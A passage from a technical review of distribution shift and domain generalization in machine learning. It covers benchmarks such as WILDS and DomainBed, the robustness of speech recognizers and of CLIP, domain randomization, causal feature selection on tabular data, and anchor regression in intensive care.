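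*WILDS* addressed a different weakness of earlier tests, which often relied on artificial shifts such as recolored digits. Koh and colleagues worked with experts in each field to assemble ten datasets with natural shifts, including photographs of animals from 323 cameras and product reviews by 2,586 people. Models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse under shift on all ten, and existing methods did not close the gap. Koh and colleagues chose only datasets with a large drop in performance, so these results do not show that natural shifts usually cause harm. They also examined several shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location in object recognition for driving.

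The product reviews show what this looks like in numbers. The task is to predict a star rating for reviewers who are not in the training data. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, list these results from the public leaderboard:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 53.3% |
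| CORAL (matches the features' means and covariances) | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 52.4% |

The last column is a form of quantile risk, since accuracy is at least that high for nine in ten reviewers. Pooled ERM was the most accurate of the four by this measure too, although it is designed to minimize average risk.

Group DRO's poor result is consistent with Dwork and colleagues' guarantee, because their theorem compares group DRO with a target error, not with ERM, and requires accurate estimates of the error in each domain. Emphasizing the worst domain may also have little effect in a large network, for the same reason that importance weights have little effect there.

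### Later benchmarks and multimodal data

Better tuning has continued to help ERM. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues in which an improved version, ERM++, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) report that ensembles, including approximate ones that average a single network's weights from different points in its training, have beaten ordinary ERM by a large margin.

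Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar test on data that combine video, sound, text or vibration. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods on six datasets, and chose settings using held-out data from the training domains. The table gives average accuracy in the new domains, with the last column showing a model trained on the new domain itself for comparison.

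| Task | Pooled ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video, sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for sentiment, but the gain of 8 points on motor faults is substantial. It is hard to know which method to use, because MBCD was the most accurate in the kitchens but the least accurate on motor faults, where it did worse than ERM. The table also reports the method that turned out best on each task, so it overstates what a developer could expect from choosing a method in advance.

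Adding more types of data did not reliably help either. On the humans, animals and cartoons, adding a measure of motion between video frames lowered ERM's accuracy from 68.9% to 67.9%.

### When does information about the domain help?

Most of these methods use the domains only in training and then predict from x alone. Zhu and colleagues ask when a model would benefit from also having information about the new domain, such as a description of it or a sample of its unlabeled inputs. They conclude that, for a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data, this information helps only if the best prediction for a given x differs between domains. They argue that in most of the standard image datasets it does not differ, since a picture of a dog shows a dog whether it is a photograph or a sketch. This would explain why pooled ERM is so hard to beat on them.

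If the best prediction for the same x differs between distributions, every model that uses x alone is at a disadvantage, however the developer trains it. Suppose half of all hospitals use one diagnostic criterion and half use another. For 40% of X-rays, the likelier of two diagnoses depends on the criterion. On those X-rays, a model given the criterion is right 80% of the time, while a model without it can be right at most 50% of the time. Including the criterion therefore raises accuracy by 30 percentage points on 40% of X-rays, or 12 points overall.

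Zhu and colleagues prove general upper and lower limits on this gain. The gain is at most the share of cases in which the informed and uninformed models disagree, which is 20% here. The lower limit depends on the informed model's margin, the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely labels. The gain is at least the average of this margin over all cases, counting it as zero where the models agree. Here the margin is 0.6, so the lower limit is 0.6 × 20%, or 12 percentage points, which is the exact gain in this example.

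The colored digits are another example. A model adjusted for the switch in colors could be right 90% of the time in the test domain, while a rule based on shape can reach only 75%.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory, but the gains vary widely. On sentences whose sentiment people often disagreed about, adding each annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. Such a large gain from details like age and home region is surprising and needs replication. On the product reviews, giving the model 20 other reviews by the same person raised average accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. On PACS, a description of the picture's style helped small image models by up to 1.6 points but did not help the large version of CLIP, which was already 98.6% accurate.

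### Guarantees from few domains or few examples

Vuong and colleagues study what a model needs to work in every domain when it is trained on only a few. They assume unlimited data from each training domain, and that the training domains together include every value of the features that cause the label. The model must be optimal in every training domain, and its features must keep all the information in x about those causes.

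Meeting both requirements is still not enough. Meeting them would be enough if, in addition, the training domains contained every combination of causal and misleading features, such as cows and camels on both grass and sand, or the model's features responded only to the causes. With few domains, a developer cannot check whether such conditions hold.

Methods that pursue them can also violate the requirements. Domain-adversarial training does this at the two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia, because making the features match removes some of the information about the disease. Vuong and colleagues suggest that combining networks helps because several networks together are likely to retain more of the relevant information than one.

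*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the average risk in new domains when training examples are also scarce. The bound is the sum of the training risk, a term for the limited sample, and a term for the distance between the old and new domains. Stronger regularization is supposed to shrink the sample term, but the stated rate is unreliable because the proof multiplies the deviation it bounds by the number of examples without rescaling the stability constant to match.

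The distance term does not depend on that step. For a loss between 0 and 1, it equals 2.83 times the average distance between an old domain and a new one, where the distance can range from 0 to 0.83. A distance of 0.1 adds 28 percentage points to the bound on the error, and a distance of 0.35 brings the bound close to 100% even if the training error is zero. Neither regularization nor more examples from the same domains can reduce this term.

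## Is very broad training data enough?

Domain generalization methods usually work with a few training domains. A developer can instead collect or simulate so much variety that most new cases resemble something in training, and then train in the ordinary way. Speech recognizers and image classifiers trained this way are far more robust than their predecessors. But the speech recognizers still fail on some speech that people understand easily, and experiments suggest that the image classifiers depend on having seen the same general kind of image in training.

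### Speech recognition

The usual measure of a speech recognizer is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Extra words can push it above 100%.

In *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a speech recognizer on a broad set of 11,940 hours of read and conversational English, with background noise mixed into 40% of the recordings. On speech recorded in real buses, cafes and streets, its error rate was 21.8%, compared with 67.9% for their previous system, although a better network also contributed to the gain. Paid human transcribers still did better on this noisy speech, at 11.8%, but the recognizer beat them in three of four tests on clean read speech.

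More training data reduced the error rates on ordinary and noisy speech by about the same proportion. With 120 hours of data, the error rate was 29.2% on ordinary recordings and 51.0% on noisy ones. With 12,000 hours, the rates were 8.5% and 13.6%. Noisy speech still caused about 1.6 times as many errors as ordinary speech, compared with 1.7 times before. The team suspected that a greater variety of speakers, rooms and microphones would matter as much as more hours, but did not have the labels to test this.

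OpenAI trained its speech recognizer Whisper on much more data, 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares Whisper with a version of the recognizer wav2vec 2.0 trained on audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech dataset. The two had the same error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings.

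| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Read news (WSJ) | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Sentences read by volunteers (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |

Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on recordings other than LibriSpeech's clean ones. Part of this reduction may come from the scoring, because Radford and colleagues developed their rules for ignoring format differences by looking at where Whisper was penalized unfairly. Some test recordings may also have been in the training data, since they removed duplicates only where they thought the risk of overlap was high.

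The benefit of more data eventually levels off. Whisper's average error on English fell from 30.5% with 3,405 hours of training data to 10.9% with 54,486 hours, but a further 12.5-fold increase reduced it only to 9.9%. A large total also does not make up for a shortage of data in one language. Across languages, the error rate halved with about every 16-fold increase in training data for that language.

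### Noise and accents in recent tests

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven current speech recognizers in October and November 2026. In one test, 107 people read a well-known passage normally and then in a whisper. Google's Gemini and Zoom's recognizer both had an error rate of 0.9% on normal speech, but on whispers Gemini's was 1.1% and Zoom's was 25.0%. With a distant microphone and several people talking in the background, every recognizer had an error rate between 38.7% and 94.9%. These errors include the 67 of the 100 recordings for which Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds.

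A shift can also break the software around a model. When Mansoor and colleagues ran recordings through a program that discards audio it classifies as silence before passing the rest to Whisper, Whisper's error on a set of whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Training Whisper on more whispers would not fix this, because the discarded words never reach it.

Results on accents vary too much for a single figure to summarize. The next table shows the error rates of large versions of Whisper in four recent tests: *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026), *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) and *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026).

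| English speech | Whisper's error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian, Common Voice | 3.6% | *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* |
| Various non-native accents | 4.1% | Tay and colleagues |
| Indian, online videos | 7.9% | Tu and colleagues |
| Indian, Common Voice | 19.0% | *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* |
| Scottish, online videos | 27.2% | Tu and colleagues |
| Nepali | about 38% | *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset* |

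The two figures for Indian English differ by more than a factor of two, so the difficulty depends on the speakers, recordings and scoring rules as well as the accent. A developer who has tested a recognizer on "Indian English" may therefore know little about how well it will work for other Indian speakers.

Newer speech recognizers have not reliably closed the gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they measured the gap in error rate between a standard American or British accent and the accent with the highest error. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. With only 16 systems, the test could easily miss a moderate improvement.

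Meta's MMS was designed to cover many more languages than the system before it in the series, but its error rate on one accent was 65 points higher. The two systems came from different companies, so the comparison does not show that a product got worse. Still, training data can become broader in one respect, such as the number of languages, without becoming broader in the respect that matters to a particular speaker.

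### Accuracy on the line

A model can do better on shifted data simply because it is better at the task. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined

effective robustness of f = accuracy of f on shifted data − β(accuracy of f on standard data)

where β gives the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. They estimated β from a large set of image classifiers, whose two accuracies lie close to a straight line once the scale is stretched near 0% and 100%. They also defined relative robustness, which is how much a training method raises a model's accuracy on shifted data.

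Suppose ordinary classifiers with 76% standard accuracy get 63% on shifted data, and those with 70% get 56%. A new training method lowers one classifier's standard accuracy from 76% to 70% and its accuracy on shifted data from 63% to 60%. Its effective robustness is now 4 points (60 − 56), but its relative robustness is −3 points (60 − 63). None of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested had large values of both.

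*Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports the same near-linear relation for several other shifts, including ones in satellite and wildlife images. The relation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for the Camelyon tissue slides. It can also reverse, as it does for the color and shape rules in the colored digits example. Gemini and Zoom have equal error on normal speech but very different error on whispers, which is another reason not to rely on the relation for models trained on different data.

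Effective robustness also depends heavily on a model's score on the standard test. The smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech, and on other recordings it was about as accurate as the best model trained on LibriSpeech. This counts as high effective robustness, though someone transcribing those other recordings would gain little by switching from the LibriSpeech model to Whisper. Radford and colleagues also cite an experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Further training on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but left its average accuracy on seven other datasets unchanged. Its effective robustness fell only because its ImageNet accuracy rose.

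### What made CLIP robust?

CLIP had much higher effective robustness than earlier image classifiers, but it differed from them in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the amount of training data, its variety, text in training, text prompts in testing, and the loss function, which rewards matching each image with its own caption.

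To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained models on the photographs and captions in the same way as CLIP. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. The variety of the training images explained most of CLIP's robustness, and the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

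Combining more sources does not always help. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Thao Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on six public collections of images and captions. No collection was best for every shift, and models trained on a mixture tended to be less robust than those trained on the best collection alone. More variety therefore helps only if it is the right kind, which a developer may not know in advance.

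### Does broad data help with unseen cases?

The main objection is that broad training data may help only by including cases that would otherwise be new to the model. Drawings are unfamiliar to a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many drawings, so testing it on drawings may involve no real shift. This does not matter to a user whose cases the training data covers, but we can learn little from such a test about how CLIP handles cases that are new to it.

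Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this objection in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They took LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, and removed images until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some test sets, but their overall accuracy stayed high, so close matches in the training data explain only part of CLIP's success.

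*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes CLIP models trained only on natural photographs and tested on drawings, paintings and other renditions. Without those styles in the training data, the models lost a substantial part of their accuracy on them. The paper concludes that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalizing to new domains.

The two results are compatible, because the first experiment left many other drawings in the training data. Together they suggest that a model can recognize a drawing of a violin without having seen a similar one, but does much better if its training data included some drawings. The word "illusion" is therefore too strong if it means that CLIP merely recalls similar images, but it is a fair warning about styles missing from the training data altogether.

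A model can do badly even on cases that occur in its training data, if they are rare. If its overall error is 1%, its error on a group that makes up 5% of that data could be as high as 20%. It could get every case wrong in a group that makes up only 0.5%.

### Randomized simulation

When real data are expensive, as in robotics, a developer can create variety in a simulator. Developers who use this method, called domain randomization, hope that if the simulations vary enough, the model will handle real data as one more variation. Josh Tobin and colleagues (2017) used it to train a network to locate objects on a table, using only simulated pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The pictures did not look realistic, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters.

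The developer has to choose how widely to vary the training conditions. Suppose a controller's best setting equals the friction c, and its loss is (setting − c)². If it cannot sense the friction, it does best on average by using the middle of the training range, and its average loss is the squared width of the range divided by 12. This is 0.0033 for a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.083, or 25 times as much, for a range of 0 to 1. A narrow range may leave out the real friction, but widening the range can move the setting away from the real value. For example, widening it from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–1 moves the setting from 0.5 to 0.7, which is worse if the real friction is 0.5. A controller with memory can avoid much of this loss by inferring the friction from how objects move.

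OpenAI automated the choice of how widely to vary the simulation in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training began in a single fixed simulation. At intervals, the system set one quantity, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and measured the controller's performance there. It widened the range if the controller did well and narrowed it if the controller did poorly. The real hand then solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution required 15 rotations, and in 20% when it required 26, the hardest case.

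This procedure chooses the range by what the controller can handle, which may have little to do with how the simulator differs from the real world. It also varies only the quantities the developer included. The speech recognizer in *Deep Speech 2* showed a similar limit. It made 1.4 times as many errors as the human transcribers on artificially mixed noise, but 1.8 times as many on real noise.

### Large language models and agents

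Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a large language model. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) that such models train in several stages, each with its own distribution. A programming question in an unusual format may resemble text from the first stage but none of the instructions from a later one. The model may then have the necessary knowledge and still fail to do what the user asked.

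Tom McCoy and colleagues showed in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that familiarity can affect a language model's accuracy even when it should be irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. They later found that o1, a model trained to reason at length, did much better but was still more accurate on likely sentences. Both models are now old, and current ones may handle such ciphers easily.

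Tay and colleagues also tested more recent general-purpose models that accept audio. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech and 52.7% on utterances of a few words. When a recording stopped mid-sentence, models sometimes completed the sentence with words that nobody had said. This is dangerous if an agent acts on the transcript, for example if "delete" becomes "delete all".

Changing the wording of a model's instructions can also cause shift. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same request to transcribe a recording. The standard deviation of the error rate across the ten versions was at most 0.6 points on English speech, but 46 points on Chinese children's speech.

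Wang and colleagues argue that no amount of training can cover everything, because a model cannot contain facts that appeared after its training. They propose an agent that diagnoses why an input is unfamiliar, chooses a response such as searching, using a calculator or asking a person, and checks the result. They are right that a search can supply a missing fact, but their formal result is only that adding such resources can extend the set of inputs a system can handle, which they call tautological. The difficult part is the diagnosis, because detectors of unfamiliar inputs are unreliable and an agent that doesn't recognize a gap in its knowledge has no reason to search.

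### How to stress-test a broadly trained model

A developer who has the training data can hold out whole sources, such as all telephone calls, or choose test cases whose nearest training examples are unusually far away. The features used to measure distance in the second method can miss important differences, as they did with the dogs that resembled cats.

Neither method is possible when the training data are secret. Even developers may not know what their data contain. Radford and colleagues found that most of the about 9,000 hours of audio labeled as Welsh in Whisper's translation training data was actually English.

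One way around this is to test on data that did not exist when the model was trained. Tu and colleagues preferred recently published videos for this reason. On Indonesian, a recognizer from the company ElevenLabs had an error rate of 22.9% on their recordings and 2.9% on FLEURS, an older public test. But FLEURS consists of read sentences and the new recordings are mostly spontaneous conversation, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to novelty. A developer could find out by collecting new recordings with the same procedure as the old test. New recordings cannot be exact copies of the training data, but they can still resemble it, so the test may involve little distribution shift.

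Artificial test data can be misleading. Tay and colleagues generated synthetic children's speech from the transcripts of real recordings. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real speech, which contained hesitations and unsteady pronunciation that the synthetic voices lacked. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* found a similar problem with images, and *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) also warns that robustness to artificial shifts does not necessarily imply robustness to natural ones.

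Shifts also need testing in combination. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a test of speech recognizers on British accents, the error rate was 6.0% on clean audio, between 9.8% and 20.0% with a single problem such as echo or overlapping speech, and 28.6% with several problems together. Testing noise only on read speech can greatly underestimate its effect on conversation. When Tay and colleagues inserted short stretches of noise between phrases, the average error on English rose from 4.1% to 6.7% for read speech, but from 19.9% to 87.6% for conversation.

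Averages can hide the failures that a stress test is meant to find. Metzger and colleagues note that only 29 of the 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speeches, contain its 15 European accents of English. If a speech recognizer's error rate rose by 30 percentage points on those 29 hours, its average over the whole collection would rise by only about half a point. Developers should therefore report the error rate for each group and for the worst tenth of recordings, and repeat the tests for every new version.

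It also helps to check that people can do the task. Human listeners had an error rate of 4.7% on samples from Tay and colleagues' benchmark, so unintelligible recordings cannot explain most of the recognizers' failures there.

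## How do the three approaches compare on the same problems?

Few studies test the three approaches on the same data. Those that do mostly use tables of records about people, and on most of these tables an ordinary model trained on every available feature is hard to beat.

### Do causal features help?

Several partially specified methods rely on causal reasoning, as does invariant risk minimization (IRM). If a cause affects the outcome in the same way everywhere, a model that uses only causes should keep working when everything else changes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several domains, and 14 tasks came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*.

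Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider set of "arguably causal" features added those whose influence on the outcome is plausible or runs in both directions. For diabetes, the causal features were education, sex, marital status and past smoking. Diet and obesity were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change what they eat and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely.

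They trained tree ensembles, neural networks and robust methods such as group DRO on each set of features, and selected models using data from the training domains. On all 16 tasks, the models with all features were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new ones, within sampling error. On seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome.

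The models with all features were more stable than the causal models on seven tasks, losing significantly less accuracy in the new domain. The causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted the most common outcome. On all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain, even though models trained on anti-causal features alone sometimes did extremely badly there.

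On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four other automatic causal methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search the data for causes usually found none, and one listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

The sizes of the feature sets explain part of these results. For hospital deaths, only 5 of 7,491 features were causal, so the model with all features had far more information. For sepsis, 39 of 40 features were arguably causal, so the model using only those was almost the same as the full one. But Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set in the new domain. The few exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all omitted the skill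 that the question tested, which is clearly a cause of the outcome.

### The reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues respond in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) that these tasks do not meet the theory's conditions. They examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: predicting income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the features labeled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. That relation hardly changed for many of the other features, so a model could safely use them.

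They also ran a test on artificial data with

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise of variance 1

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s was also 1 in testing, the model with all features did better. When s was −1, which reverses the effects of the non-causal features, the model with x alone did better.

The size of the difference is easy to calculate if the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited training data and B as the sum of the squares of the coefficients in b, the mean squared errors are

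all features: 1 + (1 − s)²B

x alone: 1 + s²B

For B = 1, the full model's error is 1 when s = 1 and 5 when s = −1, while the causal model's error is 2 in both cases. The errors are equal at s = ½, so the causal model has the lower error only if the other features' effect shrinks by more than half or reverses. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's simulations, in which causal features did best only after a strong shift.

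However, the example depends on which features are stable, not on which are causal. If a had changed sign instead, the best model would have left out the causal feature.

Machlanski and colleagues are right that the 16 tasks do not refute the causal theory, and Nastl and Hardt agree. The theory requires the data to include every cause and each cause to work the same way everywhere. Machlanski and colleagues attribute the unstable causal features to mislabeling or to causes missing from the data. Nastl and Hardt point out that a cause's effect can itself also differ between places. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching much more in Tennessee than in California.

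The reply explains the results afterward, but it does not show a developer which features to use. Knowing which features are stable in a new domain requires labels from that domain, and a feature that was stable across all the training domains can still change in the next one. Nastl and Hardt's results therefore support using all features by default, unless there is a specific reason to expect one to be misleading. Nastl and Hardt mention two cases in which causal methods may help: predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

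### Which shifts occur in practice?

Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all features works because the domains may differ mainly in how common each kind of person is. The best predictor would then be the same everywhere, as it is under covariate shift. It can stay the same even if p(y|x) changes somewhat. For example, if a person's chance of a high income falls from 80% to 60%, "high" is still the best prediction.

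But larger changes in p(y|x) are common, since they were the main cause of most of the large drops in accuracy that Liu and colleagues examined. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause these changes, which would also help explain why causal models did badly. If a table lacks an important feature, removing the non-causal features makes the problem worse, because they can partly stand in for the missing one.

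*TableShift* instead found that accuracy losses were closely related to changes in class frequencies. The two findings are compatible because a change in class frequencies normally changes p(y|x) too.

Liu and colleagues' figures come only from cases where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, so they do not show how common each kind of shift is overall. The figures also depend on how each loss is divided between changes in p(y|x) and changes in the inputs. Their method, from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, uses labels from both places and a "shared" distribution of inputs that are common in both. It attributes the change in error on this shared distribution to p(y|x) and the rest to the inputs.

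In the earlier clinic example where a second infection leaves the same shadow, the predictor's error rises by 19.5 points, from 6.5% to 26%. The method attributes 6.7 of these points to the change in p(y|x). But without the second infection the error would have been 14%, so one could also attribute 12 points to the infection. This figure is higher because shadows are more common in January than in the shared distribution.

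The kind of shift also affects how well a developer can choose between models. When Liu and colleagues created an artificial covariate shift from younger to older people, the models' accuracy before the shift explained 84% of the variation in their accuracy after it. The figure was 19% for income models moved from California to Puerto Rico and 4% for traffic accident models moved from California to Oregon. Under shifts like the last two, the model that is most accurate on the original data may be a poor choice for the new location.

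### Many small random shifts

Most methods assume that some part of the distribution stays fixed, or else prepare for the worst case. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, instead assume that everything changes slightly and at random. They divide the test distribution into many equally likely cells. Each source of training data multiplies the probability of every cell by its own random factor. In a sample of n examples from such a source, the average of any quantity differs from its true average on p* by a random error with variance of about

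(1/n + δ²) × variance of the quantity

where δ² measures the strength of the shift. Since δ² is the same for every quantity, the developer can estimate it from unlabeled inputs and apply it to the outcome as well.

The formula shows why more data from the same source eventually stop helping. If δ² = 0.001, even an unlimited sample estimates an average no better than 1,000 examples from p* would. Ten such sources with independent shifts can together match up to 10,000 examples from p*. If two large sources have independent shifts with δ² of 0.001 and 0.004, the best weights for them are 0.8 and 0.2, as they were for the two thermometers.

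Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested this by predicting incomes in other US states from Californian data, to which they gradually added data from Puerto Rico. Their method weights the two sources so that the combined shares of about 500 occupations match those in the target state. For Texas, adding some Puerto Rican data at first improved every method's predictions. As more was added, equal weighting and ordinary importance weighting got worse, but their method did not. For Washington, their method gave the Puerto Rican data almost no weight. These results are good, but the test involved only two sources, and one was clearly unlike most states.

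Data on gene activity in human tissues fit the model reasonably well. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) reports a similar pattern in sales of 50 items across ten stores. But the model does not suit a single deliberate change, such as a new diagnostic criterion, because an estimate of δ² from the inputs could miss it entirely.

### A trial in intensive care

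*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of anchor regression so far, with 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The method seems well suited to hospitals. For example, doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to severely ill patients, so use of these drugs predicts death, but the strength of the link depends on each hospital's treatment policy. The method uses the database as the anchor and penalizes differences between databases in the average prediction error. The paper also introduces a version based on decision trees, which lacks the linear version's guarantee.

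One task was to predict a patient's level of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a well-chosen penalty, the tree version reduced the squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital. These reductions are small, but in some databases a model trained only on local data would need about twice as many patients to match the improved model.

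But the results were not positive everywhere, and a developer may not achieve the best ones because they depend on the right penalty. Choosing the penalty by holding out one training database at a time gave values that were reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the most unusual ones.

In the same study, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for most of the general adult databases. They added nothing once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For the children's hospital, the outside data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients when predicting creatinine or lactate. A foundation model for intensive care, which relies on large amounts of data instead of causal reasoning, was also as useful as data from several thousand local patients, so neither approach has a clear advantage in this setting.

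### The three families side by side

None of the families can do without labels from p* altogether, but unlabeled data can reveal some violations of each family's assumptions.

| | Well-specified model | Partially specified model | Training on many distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is assumed | The family contains the truth, and p(y\|x) or p(x\|y) stays fixed | Only certain facts, such as a valid instrument, independent errors or a limit on the shift | The new domain differs from the old ones roughly as they differ from each other |
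| Can unlabeled data from p* test this? | In part: they can contradict label shift but not covariate shift | In part: surplus conditions may conflict, but shared errors stay hidden | In part: they can reveal unfamiliar inputs but not a changed labeling rule |
| Data needed | Labeled data from p0; unlabeled data from p* for weighting or a prevalence correction | An instrument, an anchor, several independent views or a known size of shift | Labeled data from many varied domains |
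| Guarantee | Nearly the lowest possible error for the sample size | A correct estimate or limited worst-case error, if the stated facts hold | Low error in most new domains from the same population, given enough domains |
| Typical failure | Confident errors where there are no training data | Invalid or weak instruments; overly cautious predictions | A new domain unlike any in training |
| Best evidence | The maximum likelihood theorem; prevalence corrections on medical data | Small gains in intensive care | Whisper's 55% fewer errors on unfamiliar recordings |

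### A diagnostic model at a new hospital

Suppose a developer has trained a pneumonia model on X-rays and patient records from 20 hospitals and wants to use it at another one. The new hospital can provide unlabeled cases and confirm a few hundred diagnoses.

A well-specified model is a good choice if the new hospital has similar equipment and diagnostic criteria and differs only in its patients. The developer can keep the model or reweight the training data if the difference comes from referrals, but a prevalence correction is more suitable if it comes from an outbreak.

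Partial specification is more useful if the developer knows how the hospitals differ and expects the new hospital to differ in the same way, but by more. For example, if the 20 hospitals vary in how readily they prescribe a drug and the new one prescribes it even more readily, anchor regression can reduce the model's reliance on that drug. If the new hospital also has three tests with independent errors, the developer can estimate their error rates without labels.

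Broad training is most promising if the 20 hospitals are varied and some of them resemble the new one. The intensive-care results suggest that it is much less promising if all 20 treat adults and the new one treats children. If the new hospital defines pneumonia differently, the developer needs to relabel the training data, give the model the definition as an input or collect local labels.

The developer can combine the approaches by first training a model on data from all 20 hospitals, using every feature they have no specific reason to distrust. The hospital then confirms the diagnoses of 300 randomly chosen patients. If the model is wrong about 10% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. The developer can also use these diagnoses to check whether a prevalence correction improves the predictions. If the developer uses some to choose between several corrections,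 they should keep others for the final test.

Local labels can also adjust the model itself. For a linear model, Londschien and colleagues minimize

squared error on local patients + α × (squared distance from the outside model's coefficients)

A large α keeps the outside model almost unchanged, while α = 0 removes its influence. The method chooses α by testing on local patients held out from the fitting. For decision trees, it keeps each tree's branching rules and updates only the predictions at the ends of the branches, which takes less data than growing new trees.

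If privacy rules prevent the hospital from sharing individual records, it may still be able to share totals, such as how many patients were in each age group and how many had pneumonia. Zhang and Rothenhäusler's method, SAGE, uses summaries like these to adjust a model in a single step. The size of the step depends on the estimated strength of the shift and the number of patients summarized. SAGE generally improved on the original model in their tests, but its guarantee holds only if the shift is random.

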